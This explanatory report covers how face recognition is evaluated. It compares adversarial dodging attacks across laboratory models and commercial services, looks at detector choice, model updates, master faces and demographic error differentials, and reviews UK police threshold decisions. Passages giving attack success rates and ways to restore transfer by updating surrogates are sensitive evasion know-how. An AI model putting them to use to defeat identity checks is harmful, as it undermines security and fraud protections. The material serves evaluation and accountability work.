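Commercial services apply their own front ends, so a laboratory test should predict their behaviour better if it includes a realistic front end. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent about 100 altered photographs to Face++ and Rekognition. The next table compares the results with laboratory figures for the same photographs on one standard model, IR152. The Face++ threshold gave a false match rate (FMR) of 1% on 300 impostor pairs, and the Rekognition threshold is the default of 80.

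| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++ | Rekognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| MI-FGSM, alignment-aware | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| SSM-Attack, alignment-aware | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

In every row, the whole-photograph test overestimated the protection on both services. For Face++, its predictions were off by an average of 31.7 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the aligned crops. The close match between 13.0% and 13.1% is partly luck, since the 95% interval for the Face++ figure runs from 7.1% to 20.2%.

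For Rekognition, the average error in the predicted success rate was 48.2 points with whole photographs and 23.8 with aligned crops. Even with aligned crops, the test predicted that SSM-Attack would succeed 72% of the time, but its actual success rate against Rekognition was 18%. A realistic front end does not correct for the difference between Rekognition's model and IR152, or for Rekognition's scores being so tightly bunched that a threshold of 80 may not correspond to the FMR used in the laboratory.

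The threshold also limits how far the 18% figure applies to police searches. Raising the threshold can only help dodging, so at the threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends to police, SSM-Attack would succeed at least 32% of the time, the rate the researchers measured at 90.

The gap between laboratory and service results could come from the recognition model as well as the front end, because both change. Comparing the ordinary and alignment-aware versions of an attack on the same service gives better evidence of the front end's effect. On Face++, taking alignment into account raised success by 43.4 points for MI-FGSM and 27.3 for SSM-Attack, with the service's model and threshold unchanged. Part of this gain may come from better transfer to unfamiliar models, since the alignment-aware photographs also did better on whole photographs in the laboratory.

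The paper is a preprint, and SSM-Attack is the researchers' own method. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the corrections, which lower SSM-Attack's success rate, but they also propose the alignment-aware version as the remedy. An independent group should repeat the commercial tests with more photographs and with changes made from other sets of surrogates.

### Does the choice of face detector matter?

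A service may also use a different face detector from the attacker's. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested the effect of such differences with 3,000 photographs of 300 people, three attacks and seven open-source detectors. They gave the attacker full access to the recognition model and changed only the preprocessing, so any drop in the attacks' success had to come from that change.

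The attacks nearly always succeeded when the attacker and the system used the same detector. When the detectors differed, the success rate depended heavily on the pair. LowKey succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker used the detector MTCNN and the system used RetinaFace, but only 22% of the time when the attacker used MediaPipe and the system used OpenCV. The method of resizing the crop had much less effect. Computing the change for several detectors and resizing methods at once improved the attacks by up to 27%.

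Parlayıcı and colleagues found that switching from MTCNN to RetinaFace lowered SSM-Attack's success only from 86.0% to 84.5%. One reason for the apparent contradiction with Croft and colleagues' results is that these two detectors were among those that agreed well in that study. Alignment probably matters too. Croft and colleagues used photographs already aligned and did not study that step, so a detector that drew a larger box gave the model a smaller face. A front end with alignment moves the eyes, nose and mouth to fixed positions whatever the size of the box, which removes much of the difference between detectors.

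An outsider doesn't know which face detector Rekognition uses or how it aligns faces. A laboratory test with several detectors and alignment methods can at least show whether an attack's success depends on a particular one.

### When the service changes

Even a result measured directly on a service may not last, because the vendor can replace the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues resubmitted their 2018 photographs in August 2020. All three services still failed on enough of the altered photographs that the researchers concluded the vendors had added no defence. But the comparison used only the same pair of celebrities, and the researchers did not know how much the vendors had retrained their models since 2018.

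Kim and colleagues repeated the 2024 impersonation attack on Rekognition in March 2026. At a threshold of 80, the success rate fell from 27.0% in the original study to 21.13% on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, and from 29.6% to 15.53% on AgeDB. The repeat used version 7 of Amazon's face model, which Amazon announced in December 2023. Kim and colleagues infer from the deadline for the original paper's final manuscript that the first study probably used version 6, and suggest that the update may explain the difference. That is plausible but unproven, because they also had to reimplement the attack, and small differences in the code could have changed its success rate.

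Results on open models suggest that alterations made using older recognisers can fail against newer ones. With aligned crops and an FMR of 1%, the same MI-FGSM files succeeded 24.4% of the time on the four standard models, which date from 2016 to 2019, but 1.9% of the time on the three newer ones. For SSM-Attack, the rate fell from 86.0% to 35.1%. Age may not be the only reason, since the standard models also served as each other's surrogates and may resemble one another.

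Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by adding one newer model to the surrogates. The success rate of alignment-aware MI-FGSM against a different newer model rose from 60.3% to 86.0%. The developer of a dodging tool can therefore recover much of the lost protection by updating the surrogates. An impersonator can do the same and submit a new image, but someone who has posted protected photographs can't alter the copies a service has already collected.

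## How the choice of people and photographs changes the result

The same attack on the same product at the same threshold can give very different results depending on the people and photographs used. At a threshold of 99, for example, the highest success rate of Kim and colleagues' 2025 attack on Rekognition was about seven times higher on celebrity portraits than on *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. Error rates without an attack depend just as much on who is in the sample.

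### Why random strangers are easy to tell apart

Two people picked at random usually differ in sex, age or ancestry, and recognition models seldom confuse people who do. In its demographic tables, NIST sorts people into two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, which makes 50 groups. If the groups were equally large, only one random pair in 50 would come from the same group. If false matches also happened only within groups, then

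FMR of random pairs = FMR within groups / 50

False matches do occur between people who differ in age, sex or race, but they are much more common between people who share these traits. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing impostors by age, sex and race raised the FMR roughly a hundredfold. A threshold that admits one random stranger in a million would then admit about one in 10,000 of those who share the target's age, sex and race. The lower rate may be the right one for a lost phone, which any stranger could find, but the higher rate is more relevant to a borrowed passport, because the borrower will choose one whose owner looks similar.

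Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, shows how much ancestry alone can matter. He charts the FMR of one Innovatrics algorithm for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, all at the same threshold:

| Where the two men were born | FMR |
| --- | --- |
| Both in Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Both in Japan | 1 in 3,700 |
| Both in Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Both in Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Both in Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
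| One in Poland, one in Ghana | 1 in a million or lower |

The threshold has a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000, yet every same-country pair in the table exceeds that rate.

Relatives are even harder to tell apart. Grother's slides put the share of Americans who have an identical twin at 0.7% and quote Apple's warning that false matches on its phones are more likely for twins, for siblings who look alike and for children under 13. Random sampling almost never pairs relatives. In a population of 10 million with that share of twins, the chance that two randomly chosen people are each other's identical twin is less than one in a billion.

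Poor photographs can cause false matches as well as false non-matches. Grother found that photographs shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels could give high scores for different people, and that turning the head sideways raised both the FNMR and the FMR. An operator who sets a threshold on sharp portraits and then uses it on blurry stills may get more errors of both kinds.

### Which groups the errors fall on

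For the 2019 study, NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US arrests, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Grother and colleagues found that FMRs often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while FNMRs usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

On the good-quality immigration portraits, the FMR was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. The FMR was also two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults.

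False non-matches followed a different pattern, which depended on the photographs. On mugshots, the FNMR was lowest for Black people and higher for Asian people and American Indians. On the lower-quality border photographs, it was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. According to NIST's current guidance, causes include underexposure of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, and cameras at the wrong height for very tall or short people. The FMR differs between groups even with excellent photographs, and NIST suggests that too few training photographs of a group can contribute.

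To see both effects, a tester has to keep one threshold for everybody, as nearly all products do. Suppose that at a threshold of 80 two groups both have an FNMR of 1%, but group A has an FMR of one in 100,000 and group B one in 1,000. A researcher who sets a separate threshold for each group, so that both have an FMR of one in 100,000, might need 90 for group B and measure an FNMR of 4% there. The researcher would report that the system misses group B four times as often, while customers using 80 for everybody would see equal miss rates and a false match rate a hundred times higher for group B. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for setting thresholds separately for each group.

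The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, replied that only four of 116 algorithms had an FMR above 1% for any group on mugshots. A low rate in every group may be good enough for unlocking phones, but it isn't for searches. Even an FMR of one in 10,000 would produce a wrong match in about 92% of searches of a gallery the size of the ACLU's.

The 2019 study found no detectable difference in false positives between groups for some search algorithms, including one from Idemia, so large differences are not inevitable. NIST's later tables, updated in March 2025, give each one-to-one algorithm's highest false match rate (FMR) among the 50 groups divided by its lowest. The impostor pairs in these tables share sex, age group and region, and the threshold gives an overall FMR of three in 100,000. In Grother's 2026 chart, which covers only young men and one algorithm, the FMR for pairs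 of Ghanaian men is about 15 times the FMR for pairs of Polish men.

### The UK's tests of police searches

The National Physical Laboratory (2023), the UK's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software for London's Metropolitan Police. Essex Police later said it would set its live cameras to a threshold of 0.6 or above to get equitable false positive rates. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*, campaigners pointed out that this figure came from the test of NEC's algorithm, while Essex used one from Corsight. It is not known what a score of 0.6 means on Corsight's scale.

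The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's software, which police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets. It then searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches, the gallery also held a reference photograph of the volunteer. Without a threshold, the software ranked that photograph first in 3,510 of those searches.

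In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the gallery, so anyone the system returned was the wrong person. The table gives the share of searches that found the volunteer when they were in the gallery, followed by the share that returned someone else when they were not.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person, all | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
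| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Whether a higher threshold reduces the inequality depends on how one measures it. Between 0.70 and 0.80, the gap between Black and White women shrinks from 57 percentage points to 10, but the ratio grows from about 5 to almost 100. (That last ratio is very imprecise, because 0.1% of the White women's searches is about one search.)

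At a similarity threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person in 98.6% to 99.6% of searches for all six groups (Asian, Black and White women and men). At 0.90 it made no false matches, but it missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for White volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers, with a rate of 83.0% for Black men.

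A false match harms somebody in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the search photograph. Most wrong candidates come from the same group as the person searched for, so the laboratory also estimated who would be returned if the mix of groups searched for matched national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they account for 1% of the arrests used. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and White men 29%, compared with 69%.

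### Raising the police threshold, and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained about losing leads. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, reports that the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again that month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but said it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

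While the higher threshold was in force, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives roughly 25,000 searches a month, so about 10,500 fewer searches a month produced a result. But a potential match may be the wrong person. On the volunteers' photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost the right person in only 7% of searches. Police photographs probably behave differently, because they come from security cameras, doorbells and phones, while the laboratory used clear head-and-shoulders pictures. If they did behave the same way, most of the lost leads would have been false. But a real suspect may score much lower on a blurry still, so the higher threshold may have hidden useful leads too. Checking this would mean following up a sample of searches, which the figures published so far don't include.

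The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds a person who is in the gallery more than 99% of the time. If this figure comes from the laboratory's thresholded results, the setting is about 0.80 or lower, where at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery returned somebody else. The Home Office describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

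None of these percentages carries over directly to real searches, because the national database holds about 19 million photographs. The simple formula would raise the 2.7% at 0.80 to 94%, but only 56% of police searches before the change returned anybody, right or wrong. Differences in the photographs, the galleries or the people in them could explain the discrepancy.

Officials defend the lower setting on the grounds that a trained operator and an investigating officer must check each candidate, and that the police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. According to Biometric Update, however, inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Wilding and Boffey report that forces had recorded none by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the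 police had questioned after a false match.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In a parliamentary answer, *Biometrics*, the minister Hanson (2025) said that tests showed it could be used with no statistically significant bias. This is a weaker claim than saying it has no bias. In the Cognitec test, the laboratory could not call the differences at 0.85 significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for White women. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant, which makes a test with fewer volunteers easier to pass. It partly guards against this by explaining that it recruited 401 people because a smaller group would have revealed less.

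### Some people are much easier to mistake

Averages for a group can hide large differences between its members. An FMR of one in 100,000 could mean that everybody faces the same small risk, or that one person in a hundred matches one stranger in 1,000 while the other 99 never match anybody. An impostor who can choose the victim would look for that one person.

The laboratory doesn't publish results for each volunteer, but its standard errors give a rough idea of how much they varied. For the 60 Black women at a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive rate was 9.9% and the standard error 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by √60 gives a standard deviation between women of about 20 points. Each woman had about ten searches, so if all of them were equally easy to mistake, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of

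√(0.099 × 0.901 / 10) ≈ 0.094, or about 9 points

The real spread is twice that. Since no rate can be below zero, many of the women must have had few or no false matches, while a minority had very many. Part of the reason may be that the gallery holds more look-alikes for some women than for others.

People also differ in how hard they are to recognise. At 0.90, the software missed the 51 Black men 17% of the time on average. The same calculation for them gives a standard deviation of 21 points, while chance alone would produce about 13. An operator who saw only the overall miss rate of 8% would not know that the system might fail some people on most of their photographs.

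### Master faces

If some faces match unusually many strangers, an attacker might construct one that matches even more. Researchers call this a master face. It requires no photograph of the victim and no scores against the victim's template, unlike the 100-score attack on Rekognition. Papers from 2020 and 2021 reported that master faces could seriously compromise face recognition.

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) disputes how far those results extend. The earlier tests used older recognition models and small photo collections, with few checks on other models or people. In the new study, master faces made with one model and tested on another did about as well as ordinary photographs of strangers.

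Both results can be right. An image that a search finds to be close to many templates in one model may be close to hardly any in another, because the models arrange faces differently. The result also depends on who is tested. If half the people in a collection are young men from one region, an image of a typical young man from that region will match more people than it would in a mixed collection. A lenient threshold adds further matches.

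The 2022 result is reassuring about attackers who don't know which model a service uses, but less so for widely used open models, which an attacker can download and search directly. The study also estimates the maximum number of people one master face could cover, and suggests that the risk may fall as models get better at separating people. That estimate assumes that the model keeps different people's templates well apart, which is least true for the groups with high FMRs.

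### What a reader needs to know about the sample

Reports should explain how the tester found the people and took the photographs. The National Physical Laboratory sensibly balanced its volunteers by ethnicity so that it could compare groups, but its overall rates therefore apply to a mix of people that no police force searches for. When it reweighted the results at 0.70 to follow arrest figures, the share of searches that returned a wrong person fell from 34% to 13%, with the same software and photographs. The ACLU's test of Rekognition, where 11 of the 28 false matches were of people of colour, can't be corrected in a similar way because the make-up of the gallery is unknown.

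Test results have to include failures. The laboratory counted a photograph that the software could not process as a search that returned nobody, which lowered the success rate. It also marked the eyes by hand in 28 photographs with suspicious results and could then run the search again. Police operators can do this too, but correcting mainly the photographs that went wrong can make a product look better. At 0.80 the software missed about 35 of its 3,513 targets, so a few repeated searches could noticeably change the number of misses.

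The laboratory left out comparisons between the two identical twins among its volunteers. It explained that the software never mistook one twin for the other but gave their comparisons scores typical of two photographs of the same person. Because the laboratory disclosed this, readers know that the published false positive rates don't cover identical twins.

Striking examples also can't show how often failures occur. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to false matches by March 2026. Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking. Her case proves that the checks between a match and an arrest can fail, but the failure rate depends on the number of searches and on the cases nobody documented.

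One successful attack doesn't show how often the attack works. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 photographs has a 63% chance of getting at least one success to publish. A success on the first photograph and a success after 999 failures look identical in a demonstration. Examples can also favour the product. Grother shows that recent algorithms can find his 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, even from a picture with his head turned 90 degrees. This is impressive, but it doesn't show how often the algorithms would succeed with other people's faces.

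Reporting results for each person, or at least how much they vary between people, would show whether a few individuals account for most of the errors. Grother and colleagues also ask that reports of differences between groups state the type of error, the stage at which it arose, the threshold and the consequences for the person affected.

Comparisons between products or attacks are most informative when they use the same images. Suppose product A fails on 30 of 1,000 genuine pairs and product B fails on 20. If the products were equally good and each was tested on its own 1,000 pairs, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But if both were tested on the same pairs and both failed on 18 of them, then A alone failed on 12 pairs and B alone on 2. A split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time if the products were equally good. Readers can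 do this calculation only if the tester publishes which pairs each product got wrong, rather than just the two error rates.
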